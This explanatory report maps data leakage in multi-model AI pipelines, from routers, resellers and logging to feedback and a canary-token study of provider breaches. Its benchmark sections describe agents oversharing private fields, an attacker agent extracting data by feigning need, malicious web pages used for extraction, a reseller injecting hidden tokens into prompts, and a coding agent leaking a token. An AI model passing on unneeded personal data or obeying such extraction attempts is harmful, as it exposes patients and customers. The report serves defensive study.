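# Where sensitive data leaks in multi-model AI pipelines that use outside services

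## What a multi-model pipeline sends, and to whom

An AI pipeline is a system in which several AI models and tools handle one task, in turn or together. Most of the models are large language models, which take in and produce text. An insurer, for example, might have one model sort incoming complaints, a second draft replies and a third check the drafts against company policy. Often at least one of the models runs on another company's computers, so every request to it sends text outside the organisation.

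FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists several practical reasons why organisations accept this. The best models may be proprietary, so outsiders cannot run a copy. Graphics processors are expensive and sometimes scarce, and a data centre may wait a long time for the extra power and cooling they require. An organisation that does not want to send text out can run a local model on computers it controls, but it must then obtain and pay for the processors, power and cooling itself.

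### How one call feeds the next

The orchestrator is the software that connects the parts of a pipeline. It picks the next model or tool and assembles its input. In the basic cycle, it builds a prompt, sends it to a model, and puts the answer into the next prompt. A prompt usually opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives a model before any user's message, followed by the user's text and any documents or search results the step needs. Text that one model produces for another model or tool is called an intermediate output. End users see only the final answer, so they can't tell what the intermediate outputs contained.

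Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes three arrangements that cover most of the systems the company has seen in production. In a sequential workflow, each step works on the output of the previous one. In a parallel workflow, several models work at once, sometimes on the same text, as when one model answers a query while another screens it for safety problems. In the third arrangement, which Anthropic suggests for customer emails, one model drafts a text and revises it in response to another model's critiques until it is good enough or the loop reaches a set limit. These critiques are a form of feedback, a term that also covers ratings, corrections and error messages sent back to a model or its provider. Feedback often repeats part of the text it is about, so personal data can travel backwards through a pipeline as well as forwards.

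### An example: the clinic's letters

In this invented example, a clinic uses a pipeline to draft replies to patients' letters. Each letter holds 12 items of personal data: the patient's name, date of birth, home address, phone number, email address, patient number and insurance number, a diagnosis, a medicine, the date of the last appointment, the doctor's name, and the name of the relative who drives the patient to the clinic. The orchestrator runs on the clinic's own server and handles each letter as follows.

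1. It sends one query, based on the letter, to an outside search tool.
2. It sends the letter and the search results to an outside model, which drafts a reply. This call goes through a router, a service that takes a request through one interface and passes it to one of many inference providers. An inference provider is the company whose computers run the model and produce the answer.
3. It sends the draft to a second company's model, which checks it. This call does not use the router.
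4. It sends the checker's comments back through the router to the first model, which redrafts the reply.
5. A member of staff reads the new draft and can press a rating button, which sends feedback to the drafting model's provider.

An outside logging service stores every model call. The record of all the calls in a run is called a trace. Nobody at the clinic has set up trimming, so each call includes the text that came before it.

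### Why later calls carry more

That last detail is common because a model retains nothing from earlier calls, and the application has to supply the history. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless by default and that the application sends the full conversation history with each request. The model's earlier answers go back unchanged, including any blocks that contain its reasoning or tool requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same method, in which the developer appends each answer to the input of the next request.

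If each step adds *k* tokens (words or pieces of words, the unit in which providers bill) and the application resends everything, call number *n* carries *nk* tokens. The first *n* calls together carry *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. Ten steps therefore produce 10*k* tokens of text but transmit 55*k*, and the contents of the first prompt are sent ten times. In the clinic's pipeline, the drafting call carries the letter, the checking call carries the letter and the draft, and the redrafting call carries both plus the comments, so all three calls include the relative's name.

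Anthropic and OpenAI now offer to store the conversation, so that later requests send only the new messages. Anthropic's version is in beta and deletes a conversation no more than an hour after its last use. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but items in its conversation objects have no such limit. The text crosses the network less often, but the provider has to hold it between calls. OpenAI still bills for all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses. When the next step runs at a different company, the orchestrator has to send whatever history that step requires, because the second company does not have the first one's copy.

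A developer can cut the history down. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the reference for its toolkit for building agents (models that work through a task over several steps, often with tools), provides for a function that filters what the next agent receives, but the developer has to write it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reviewed popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems and found little protection for the messages between agents. In CrewAI those messages carry the full task context, and in MetaGPT every agent can see the messages of every role. The designers had concentrated on getting agents to cooperate, which is easier when everything is passed along.

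### Who receives the text, and what each one needs

Encryption protects text while it travels between two machines, but each company along the route operates one of those machines and can read the text there. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the whole exchange is readable inside the router. According to research by the security company Dragos, summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), every hop, including those beyond the router, can see the entire prompt and response.

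A router may see the text of a prompt, but it needs to read almost none of it to do its basic job. It has to identify the caller, choose an account with a provider, attach that account's credential, forward the request, relay the answer and record how many tokens to bill. Xie and colleagues built a router that confined the text to a sealed hardware component, where its operator could not access it. The operator's own software worked with account and model labels, token counts, status and timing, and the system still completed every request in their tests. Some routers may also convert requests from one company's format to another's, store answers for reuse, or screen for illegal content, and they do handle the text for those tasks.

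A reseller is a company or person who sells access to a model that someone else runs or made. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers that pass requests on, which it calls relays. Customers use them for lower prices, easier payment, or models that are unavailable in their region. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses the name "shadow APIs" for services that claim to give indirect access to official models. The customer hands over the messages, instructions, tool permissions and settings, and can inspect the answer and the bill, but usually not what the reseller sent onward. A reseller needs only the information a basic router needs, which is where to send the request and what to charge.

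A customer can also end up with a reseller without choosing one. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a router that forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace of resellers without telling customers. After the same research, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced checks of network paths for requests that may be forwarded to third parties. A list of recipients based on the clinic's own contracts may therefore be incomplete.

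Of these companies, the inference provider has the strongest reason to receive the text, because its model needs the text to answer. This need lasts for the seconds or minutes of processing and does not by itself justify storing the text afterwards. Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. Providers that do keep text often say they do so for safety monitoring, which means checking model traffic for misuse by people, misbehaviour by the model, or intrusion. OpenRouter, a large router, has a separate category for providers that may keep prompts and responses from any request, but only to prevent abuse.

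Tool companies need much less data. A search engine needs a query of a few words, which seldom has to identify a patient. The engine's own policy determines how it handles the query, because OpenRouter's listed data policies cover the model providers but not the search engines, sandboxes and other third-party services a request may use.

The data a logging service needs depends on the purpose of the log. Each entry in Cloudflare's *Logging* can include the prompt and the response, along with the provider, time, status, token usage, cost and duration. The numbers are enough for someone watching costs or looking for slow calls, but someone trying to find out why a model gave a patient the wrong clinic hours will probably have to read the exchange. OpenRouter stores figures such as token counts and response times for every request, but it logs the text for a customer only if the customer turns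 that on.

### What counts as a leak

From here on, a leak means data reaching someone who does not need it or was not meant to have it. This does not require a break-in, bad intent or proof of harm, so some leaks happen while every component works as designed.

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent, audited in a real healthcare workflow, that returned a clean confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent verifying the booking. A review of the final output would have missed this. No outsider obtained the data, so they distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping data from outsiders, from data minimisation, which limits what even trusted parts of a system receive. They also separate exposure, where an agent handles data internally, from leakage across a trust boundary, and both from actual harm, such as an attacker reading the logs. The definition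 above is broader than their definition of leakage because it includes excess data that stays within the system.

Need is the harder condition to apply, because almost any detail might improve a reply a little, and a test that accepted "might help" would find almost no leaks. *AgentLeak* avoids this problem by specifying in advance which fields a task needs. Let *V* be the set of sensitive fields and *A* the subset that the task requires. A leak occurs when a field in *V* but not in *A* appears in any channel, such as a message, tool request, log or stored file. For example, a scheduling agent is allowed the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. The permitted set can also differ by channel, so a field allowed in a message between agents may not be allowed in a log. For the clinic, *V* has 12 fields, and someone has to decide on *A* separately for the drafting provider, the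 checker, the search company and the logging service.

Data can reach the wrong recipient, or a legitimate recipient can keep it for the wrong reasons, in several ways. The starting point is an intended disclosure to a contractor, as when the clinic sends the letter to a provider to get a draft. This is not a leak to the extent that the provider needs what it receives, but the clinic still loses control of the data. FINOS's *Hosted-provider data-handling exposure* lists this loss of control as a threat in its own right where the provider offers no clear encryption, retention limits or deletion guarantees, because the institution cannot control data it no longer holds.

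The medical record was a case of careless disclosure. A default passed it to the second agent, though nobody had decided that the agent should have it. A forgotten log setting discloses data in the same way.

Theft involves someone who was never meant to have the data. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches at inference providers, which Dragos found by planting canary tokens in about two million prompts. A canary token is a unique fake secret, such as a login key to an empty account, that is put in only one place. If anyone uses it, someone has read what was stored there. A reseller can also steal customers' prompts without a break-in, by turning on request logging.

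Later reuse is harder to spot because the recipient was already entitled to the data and only the purpose has changed. OpenRouter gives a 1% discount to customers who let it use their prompts and answers to improve its product. If customers opt to share logs under Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* terms, human reviewers may read and annotate them, and Google asks the customers to confirm that they have the necessary permissions. The clinic would have to confirm that it has its patients' permission.

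## Listing every copy of the data a pipeline makes

To judge whether a recipient needed a piece of data, one first has to know that the recipient got it. The work therefore starts with an inventory, which has one row for each time text passes from one part of the pipeline to another. Each row records five things:

- the sender
- the recipient, by company name
- the sensitive fields that the text contains
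- where the recipient stores the text
- how long it stays there, and which setting or contract term decides this

A request that travels through a router takes two rows, one for the router and one for the inference provider.

A recorded run of the pipeline is a better source for the inventory's rows than a diagram, because it shows what was sent beyond what the designers intended, such as the history that the orchestrator attached. The run should use an invented letter, since recording a real one would create another copy of a patient's data. Making one step fail on purpose also helps, because a run without errors contains no error messages or retries. The recording covers only the first company on each route, so someone has to find the companies behind it by reading that company's documentation or asking.

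Filling in the fields requires reading the text, because models often reword the data they pass on. For example, a model may write that a patient takes diabetes medicine without mentioning the diagnosis code. El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 leaks from their benchmark, *AgentLeak*, by detection method. In 184 of them, the model had reworded the data, so a search for exact values or standard formats had missed it.

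The rows fall into seven channels: final answers, messages between models, tool arguments, shared memory, logs and traces, files, and feedback.

### Final answers

People read the final answers anyway, and most of the privacy tests and filters that El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed cover little else. Their benchmark measures how much a check of the final answer misses. It has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, legal work and corporate administration. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs three. Two experts separately rated every field, and a field counted as needed only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. Half of the scenarios include an attempt to extract data, for example through a malicious web page, and the rest contain no attack.

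The researchers ran every scenario on five models: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini (both from OpenAI), Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large. Of the 5,000 runs, they discarded 21 that had timed out or left incomplete records, leaving 4,979 traces. Each trace covers the same task twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. A channel counts as leaking if it contains even one field outside the permitted set. Software looked for planted markers and standard formats such as card numbers, and a small language model then judged whether the text disclosed a field in different words. On 1,000 test samples, this procedure missed about 7% of leaks and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean samples.

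| What leaked in the two-agent version | Share of the 4,979 traces |
|---|---|
| The final answer | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| At least one of these | 68.9% |
| Messages or memory, but not the final answer | 41.7% |

The 68.8% is the share of runs in which at least one message leaked, not the share of messages that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues also give a rate of 57.8% for internal channels, which is the average of 68.8% for messages and 46.7% for memory. The share of runs with a leak in at least one of these channels is 68.8%, because memory almost never leaked when the messages were clean.

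They describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss, but it is 2,076 runs divided by all 4,979, including those with no leak. Among the runs that leaked somewhere, about 60% (41.7 ÷ 68.9) had a clean final answer, so the audit would miss a larger share of them than 41.7%. Healthcare was the worst area, with a clean answer and a leak in an internal channel in 62.4% of its runs, compared with 24.6% for corporate tasks.

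All five models date from 2024. The size of the gap depends a lot on the scenarios. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, about as often as in runs with one. But when the same researchers tested four popular frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. They attribute the difference to the attacks, which doesn't fit with the 69.3% rate in runs without one. In a third set of scenarios, used to compare defences, final answers leaked more often (48%) than internal channels (31%). Even there, a filter on final answers cut leaks in the answers to 1% but left the internal channels at 31%. Although the percentages vary, a clean final answer is weak evidence that nothing leaked elsewhere in the run.

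### Messages between models

Models usually send each other ordinary prose, with nothing to mark which parts the recipient may reuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the receiving agent cannot tell what the sender meant to include from what the sender should have removed, so both can end up in the agent's replies and in its messages to other agents. A field that enters one message should therefore be listed in every later row too, unless the recording shows that it dropped out.

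Newer models still pass on too much. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 tasks in which several employees share one system of agents. Every model had instructions to put privacy first. When all messages went through a coordinator, the share of unneeded facts that the agents disclosed ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 57.9% for Kimi K2.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 15.6%. These are shares of facts, so they can't be compared with the shares of runs in *AgentLeak*. At least 84% of runs either disclosed something they should not have or failed to collect a fact that the task needed.

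GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, disclosed 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact the task needed, and 42.9% of the facts that only looked relevant. In the clinic's letters, the name of the relative who drives the patient is probably an attached detail, because it would come in the same sentence as the appointment.

Models also differ so much that an inventory made with one may not hold after a switch to another. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested computer-use agents on everyday assistant requests. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0% of the runs where it attempted the task and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of their tasks.

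Besides the addressee, each row needs to name every other model that can read the message. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, studied how the connections between agents affect leaks. They gave a private document to one agent in a group of four to six, and made another agent an attacker that asked for information as if the shared task required it. With six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the private items when every agent could read every other agent's messages, and 13.0% when the agents formed a chain. Within the chain, the rate fell with each step between attacker and target:

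| Steps between attacker and target | Private items recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

Most of the leakage happened in the first three or four of ten rounds. GPT-4o leaked far less, 4.5% in the fully connected group and 2.2% in the chain. Dates and places leaked more easily than names or official numbers.

Liu and colleagues used invented data and an agent trying to extract it, so their rates do not measure accidental oversharing. But accidentally shared data takes the same route. Where every agent sees every message, as in MetaGPT, one message needs a row for each agent. If the agents run on models from different companies, each of those companies receives the message.

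### Tool arguments, shared memory, logs and files

Tool arguments are the inputs that a model writes for a tool, such as a search query. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in between 62% (GPT-4o-mini) and 86% (Llama 3.3 70B) of scenarios. Each query needs its own row in the list, because several harmless-looking queries can together reveal a fact that none of them contains. The tool's result also needs a row, because the orchestrator adds it to the next prompt.

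Shared memory is a store that several agents can read, sometimes long after the task has ended. Its row has to list everyone with access and when entries expire. Memory can make messages cleaner without reducing leaks. When Gupta and colleagues gave agents running GPT-5.6 Sol a mix of private and shared memory, the share of unneeded facts in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, partly because they sent fewer messages. But the share of restricted facts that became available to the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

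Logs and traces copy everything the other channels carry, and often the model's reasoning too. In the sample of 100 scenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent sensitive data to tools in 74%, but such data appeared in the logs in 85%, because the model's reasoning included details that it left out of its tool requests. Retention time varies by service and settings. LangSmith, a logging service from the agent-software company LangChain, deletes a trace's inputs and outputs when the retention period ends but may keep some metadata indefinitely.

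Files include drafts, attachments, exports and the easily forgotten test sets that developers build from real traffic. A LangSmith customer can copy a trace's text into a dataset, and LangChain then keeps that copy indefinitely, even after the trace expires. According to LangChain, by default, deleting the copy blanks it only in the current version of the dataset, so the customer has to request a "hard delete" to remove the text from every version.

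### Feedback

Feedback needs rows of its own because it often ends up under different storage rules from the text it repeats. It takes several forms.

**Critiques.** A judging model has to receive the text it judges, so every critique requires at least two transfers, one to the judge and one back. If the clinic's checker names the brother when it tells the drafting model to leave his name out, the drafting provider receives the name. That provider already has the name from the letter, unless the clinic removed it before the drafting call, in which case the comment reveals it.

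Repeated exchanges add to this. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) ran conversations between two agents on 4,410 combinations of task and invented personal profiles, using open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. Leakage rose by up to three times between one turn and six, though from a low base. At six turns, Llama 3.1 8B had disclosed about 0.8% of the facts it should have withheld, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 4.7%. The agents worked on tasks such as negotiating with a landlord, so the increase in a revision loop may differ. For a loop, the inventory should count the maximum number of rounds the orchestrator allows.

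**Error messages.** Software often quotes the value it rejected so that a person or a model can correct it. If a booking tool rejects a date of birth in the wrong format, the error message may include the date. The orchestrator puts that message into the next prompt, and the logging service stores both the message and the prompt. Some systems also send errors to a separate tracking service or a developer's inbox, neither of which receives data from ordinary calls.

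**Retries.** A retry sends the whole request again. If the first attempt timed out waiting for an answer, the provider may already have the text and now receives it twice. A router may send the second attempt to a different provider, so another company receives the data. Developers do not always write the retry code themselves. For example, LangChain's client software for LangSmith automatically repeats calls that the service has temporarily refused.

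**Rating buttons** usually send the provider the conversation along with the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years when someone gives a thumbs rating in its commercial products. By default it does not train models on commercial customers' data, but it may train on conversations that come with feedback. It first separates the feedback from the user and customer IDs, but this may leave a patient's name in the text. Raw content from connected sources such as Google Drive is not included unless someone has copied it into the conversation. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch ratings off.

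OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* covers the Playground, a web page where developers try out prompts. Feedback sharing there is off by default. Once an account owner turns it on, a member who presses thumbs-down can share the conversation up to that point, including inputs, outputs and uploaded files. OpenAI asks customers not to share sensitive or confidential information this way, and accounts with zero data retention cannot join. The article gives no storage period for shared feedback, so a customer would have to ask. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation behind a rating even if the user has opted out of training, which is a risk if staff paste letters into personal accounts.

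Google's terms vary with the type of account. Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, on its document tool Gemini Notebook, sets a three-year limit on keeping reviewed feedback and the content sent with it, which Google disconnects from the user's account. Human reviewers do not see conversations on Google's business and school plans, even if a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.

These terms all cover rating buttons in the companies' own products. In an application that an organisation builds itself, the developer chooses where the button sends the rating, so the row for it has to come from the code.

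Feedback can also extend how long an existing copy is kept. Under the rules in LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?*, any feedback extended a LangSmith trace's retention from 14 days to 400. Since then, LangChain has changed the rules so that ratings entered in LangSmith's own interface no longer extend a trace, and ratings sent by software do so only if the request specifies it. New automatic evaluators, which score traces, and new automation rules still extend traces unless the customer opts out. A rule extends the whole trace even if only one call in it matches. Traces stored on LangSmith's cloud service since 14 September 2026 are kept for at most 180 days, but older traces keep their longer periods, so the inventory should record when each trace was stored. Enterprise customers can now block all extensions, though LangChain notes that this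 does not shorten retention for traces already extended.

### The clinic's ten copies

The inventory below lists the outside companies that receive text from one of the clinic's letters. Each time text from the letter reaches one of these companies counts as one copy, whether or not the company stores it.

| Step | Outside recipient | Fields carried | What decides the storage time | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
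| Search | Search company | Whatever the query contains | The search company's policy | 1 |
| First draft | Router, drafting provider | All 12 | Each company's policy and the clinic's settings | 2 |
| Check | Checking company | All 12, some of them again in the draft | The checking company's policy | 1 |
| Redraft | Router, drafting provider | All 12, some of them again in the draft and comments | Same as for the first draft | 2 |
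| Stored traces | Logging service | All 12, in each of three model calls | The retention setting, and any evaluator or rule that extends it | 3 |
| Rating | Drafting provider | The conversation, including the letter | The provider's terms for feedback | 1 |

One letter therefore produces ten copies at five outside companies, and nine of them contain the whole letter. The logging service has three because it stores each model call separately and each call repeats the letter. The drafting provider also receives three, possibly under two sets of terms. The clinic may have negotiated short storage for the drafting calls, while the copy that comes with the rating stays for years.

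Ten is a minimum. It leaves out copies on the clinic's own server, in the recipients' backups and at any company that the router or a provider uses in turn, and it assumes that nothing goes wrong. If the redrafting call times out and the orchestrator repeats it, the router, the provider and the logging service may each get one more copy, which would make 13. If the router sends the second attempt to another provider, the letter reaches a sixth company.

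## What routers, providers and resellers do with the prompts they receive

An inventory lists the companies that receive the text, and contracts and settings describe what they are supposed to do with it. Customers can't see what the companies actually do, because it happens on the companies' own computers. A study that Dragos published in November 2026 tested their behavior from outside and found thieves inside three providers, resellers reading their customers' requests, and companies using data from requests marked as private.

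### How a planted secret works as evidence

Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and decoy credentials as canary tokens. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), a news account of the study, the credentials included working keys to empty Amazon Web Services accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Dragos recorded which model, router and privacy setting went with each secret, so when someone used a key, the company could trace it to the prompt that contained it.

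A secret's use proves that someone read the prompt only if the secret could not have come from anywhere else. Nobody could guess a long random key. A thief could have stolen the list of secrets that Dragos had to keep, but then the used keys would have been ones sent to services across the test. In the largest breach, they had been sent to one provider during a few short periods.

A router could also have copied a prompt. Sending the same kind of request by several routes can help show whether the router or the provider copied it. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026), written for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping secrets out of prompts, reports that scrapers (programs that collect links and visit them) came back for planted links two or three days after a request, whichever router had carried it. This suggests that a company further along the route copied the prompts.

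An opened link is weaker evidence of misuse than a used key, because plenty of software opens links automatically, to fetch a page for the model or check it for malware. A visit days later means that some system stored the link, but not necessarily that a person read anything. Logging in with a stranger's key is much harder to explain innocently.

The method also detects only readers who act on what they read. It would miss an employee who read prompts out of curiosity or a company that quietly trained a model on them, so the study's findings are a minimum.

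Dragos also traced the routes, using what Moore, its chief research officer, calls "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the machines a message passes through. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router passes back the error it received from the next company, which exposes the chain. It traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system that it could not identify, so even a careful inventory of those routes would be missing a company name.

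### Breaches that three providers had not noticed

Attackers had been taking data from inside three inference providers, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News reports that Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to the provider with the largest breach, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker got every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran.

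Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation of the pattern and that nobody has confirmed the cause. If Dragos is right, the attacker copied the requests before the provider would have applied any retention setting, so no setting could have protected them. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR, and Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

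One rented server held secrets from two of the providers, which suggests that a single attacker had broken into both. The thieves tried some keys within hours, and the stolen keys were used for tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services. An organisation whose prompts contain a live password or key may have very little time to replace it if it is stolen.

The clinic's letters contain no keys, which makes a theft harder to notice. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the three providers were also handling real customers' requests, which Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied along with the test prompts. A thief looking for credentials might never open a letter about diabetes medicine but would still have it, and nothing would alert the clinic.

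### Resellers who read the requests

The second kind of finding concerns sellers on the marketplace that Dragos tested, which sends each request to the cheapest seller. Several sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and read what came through. *Privacy Violations in LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which Dragos stresses that the sellers used standard logging and did not have to get around any controls. Anyone who sells on such a marketplace can probably do the same, and the marketplace's software would detect nothing unusual.

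The sellers looked like private individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. The same computer was used to test several of the planted AWS keys, including one that had reached it through the router that was secretly passing traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped the forwarding.

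Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so its customers could not know everything the model had been given.

Some cheap access is sold through accounts the seller does not own. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the study, reports Dragos's view that part of the low-priced capacity on reseller marketplaces runs on stolen keys. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has investigated such services, which it calls transfer stations. In some of its cases, attackers found an accidentally exposed credential and used it in a transfer station within minutes, and the owner's bill reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped it.

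Unit 42 focuses on the owner's financial losses, but the arrangement also affects the people whose prompts run under the robbed owner's account. The owner's settings determine what the provider keeps of those prompts, and the owner's logs may contain their text.

### Links opened in spite of a privacy setting

The third finding concerns a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name in its post. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened planted links from over half of the test prompts its models received, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. These shares cover only requests to this lab's models, not the rest of the two million. The lab's systems opened links from marked requests at least as often as from the others, so the marking either never reached the system that collected the links or had no effect on it.

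The same scraper also visited links from prompts that Dragos had sent to US companies reselling the lab's models. A customer who chose a US host might reasonably have assumed that the text would stay with that host.

Two more episodes are harder to explain as routine processing. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. A program on another cloud service tried to download private code repositories that the prompts mentioned, but only for this lab's models.

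The lab is MiniMax, which Reuters revealed on 26 November on the basis of Dragos's investigation, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, also gives the company's reply. MiniMax said that, to scan for threats, its security system had automatically opened links in requests that arrived through other companies. It said it had deleted the links, stopped the practice and found no evidence that full conversations leaked. It did not comment on the Feishu message or the attempts to download code.

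MiniMax's explanation fits part of the evidence. A scanner would open links in bulk and on a schedule, whichever router had carried them. But a scanner that visits a link days after the request has to store the link until then, so part of the prompt was kept despite a promise to keep nothing. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on the warning that OpenRouter emailed to its users, gives the delay as 40 to 130 hours.

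The Feishu message is the strongest sign that people had access too. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted the whole link got it from somewhere else. Dragos concludes that this person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored list of complete links would explain the message equally well. The difference matters to a customer like the clinic, because a system that stored only links would not have kept any of an ordinary patient's letter.

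Like MiniMax, one large US provider returned to an old link. It was still visiting the secret link more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to the provider's search service. A search service has a reason to open links, but not an obvious reason to keep visiting one for that long.

### What the companies did next

On 22 November, OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offer of one model). Dragos had flagged some of these providers, and OpenRouter dropped other endpoints as a precaution. OpenRouter says the tests showed no breach of its own systems, it has notified all potentially affected customers, and an endpoint must pass validation before it regains ZDR status. It is also adapting Dragos's method to keep testing. A customer who limited requests to ZDR endpoints before that date may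 well have used one that no longer qualifies.

OpenRouter links to notices from three providers, which describe different causes. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts sent to its shared inference service in June and July. According to Cornelißen, an AI coding agent working on a public code repository mistakenly included an access token for a private one. Someone used the token to download stored samples of customers' prompts and searched them for credentials. The samples came from requests to three models (MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6), mostly on four days between 24 June and 14 July. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

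Novita reported, without giving dates, that a routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them. Such an error is one way a request to a hosting company can reach the lab that made the model. In the third notice, Phala reported that an attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections.

Another US provider, Atlas Cloud, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had submitted as exposed.

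### How far the findings reach

Dragos's post does not name the three breached providers, and according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, as of 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three it removed. The two groups may or may not be the same companies. Together's last listed date, 14 July, is close to the start of the earliest breach Dragos describes, but that is weak evidence of a match. OpenRouter also says that not all affected providers have posted publicly, so a provider's absence from its list does little to show that it was unaffected.

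Dragos sells security services and benefits from alarming results, but much of what it found is supported by companies with reason to play it down. OpenRouter acted after its own investigations. MiniMax confirmed that it had opened links, and Together and Novita confirmed that customers' text had ended up where it shouldn't have, although their notices don't show that these were incidents Dragos had detected.

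It is much less clear how typical the tested services are. The counts of two million prompts and 2,000 routes don't show how many providers were involved, so the three breaches can't be turned into a rate. The clearest cases concern routers, marketplace sellers, and hosts that run or resell other companies' models. Customers who buy directly from a model's maker have fewer companies on the route, and the reseller findings don't apply to them. But the study doesn't show that direct access is safe, because a breach of the maker's own systems would not be visible from outside until someone used a stolen secret.

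Dragos baited its prompts with the kind of data that thieves can test and sell immediately. Its fake keys therefore can't show how often thieves or staff exploit ordinary personal data.

### The software in between

Even if a provider keeps all its promises, prompts can still leak through the software that connects the pipeline's parts. That software is an attractive target because it holds the credentials for every provider the pipeline uses, and all the prompts pass through it.

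In March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that many developers use to call different companies' models through one interface. The altered versions collected credentials from the machines that installed them. The public index that distributes LiteLLM removed them within hours, but automated systems often install new versions as soon as they appear. An organisation that installed either version has to replace every credential on the affected machines, including those unrelated to AI.

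This kind of attack also supplies resellers with stolen credentials. Unit 42 describes malicious packages in the npm registry, from which JavaScript developers install code, that steal credentials and then infect any other software the developer releases. It expects the stolen credentials to supply transfer stations for years. One careless installation at a company can therefore provide the credentials behind the cheap model access that another company buys, and the second company's prompts then go to the thieves.

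The inventory should therefore list the orchestrator, the router's client software and any library that handles credentials, each with its version number, even if they run on the organisation's own server and normally send nothing elsewhere. When a maker announces a compromised version, the organisation can then check at once whether it installed that version.

### What zero data retention covers

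A ZDR promise rules out only routine storage. That leaves room for exceptions, which differ between companies and usually sit in the documentation or the contract:

- The provider may keep requests that its safety filters flag as possible misuse.
- It may keep data that a law or a court requires it to keep.
- Features such as saved conversations, uploaded files and delayed processing need storage to work, so the promise often leaves them out.
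- Token counts, times and account details usually stay on record for billing.

The MiniMax case suggests also asking about extracted data. If a company's security scanner pulls a link out of a prompt, the company may treat the link as security data, while the customer would consider it part of the prompt.

ZDR also does not protect the text during processing, when an attacker who controls the provider's computers can read it. It is more useful against theft from storage. Whoever took the prompts from Together downloaded stored samples, which a provider that stores nothing would not have.

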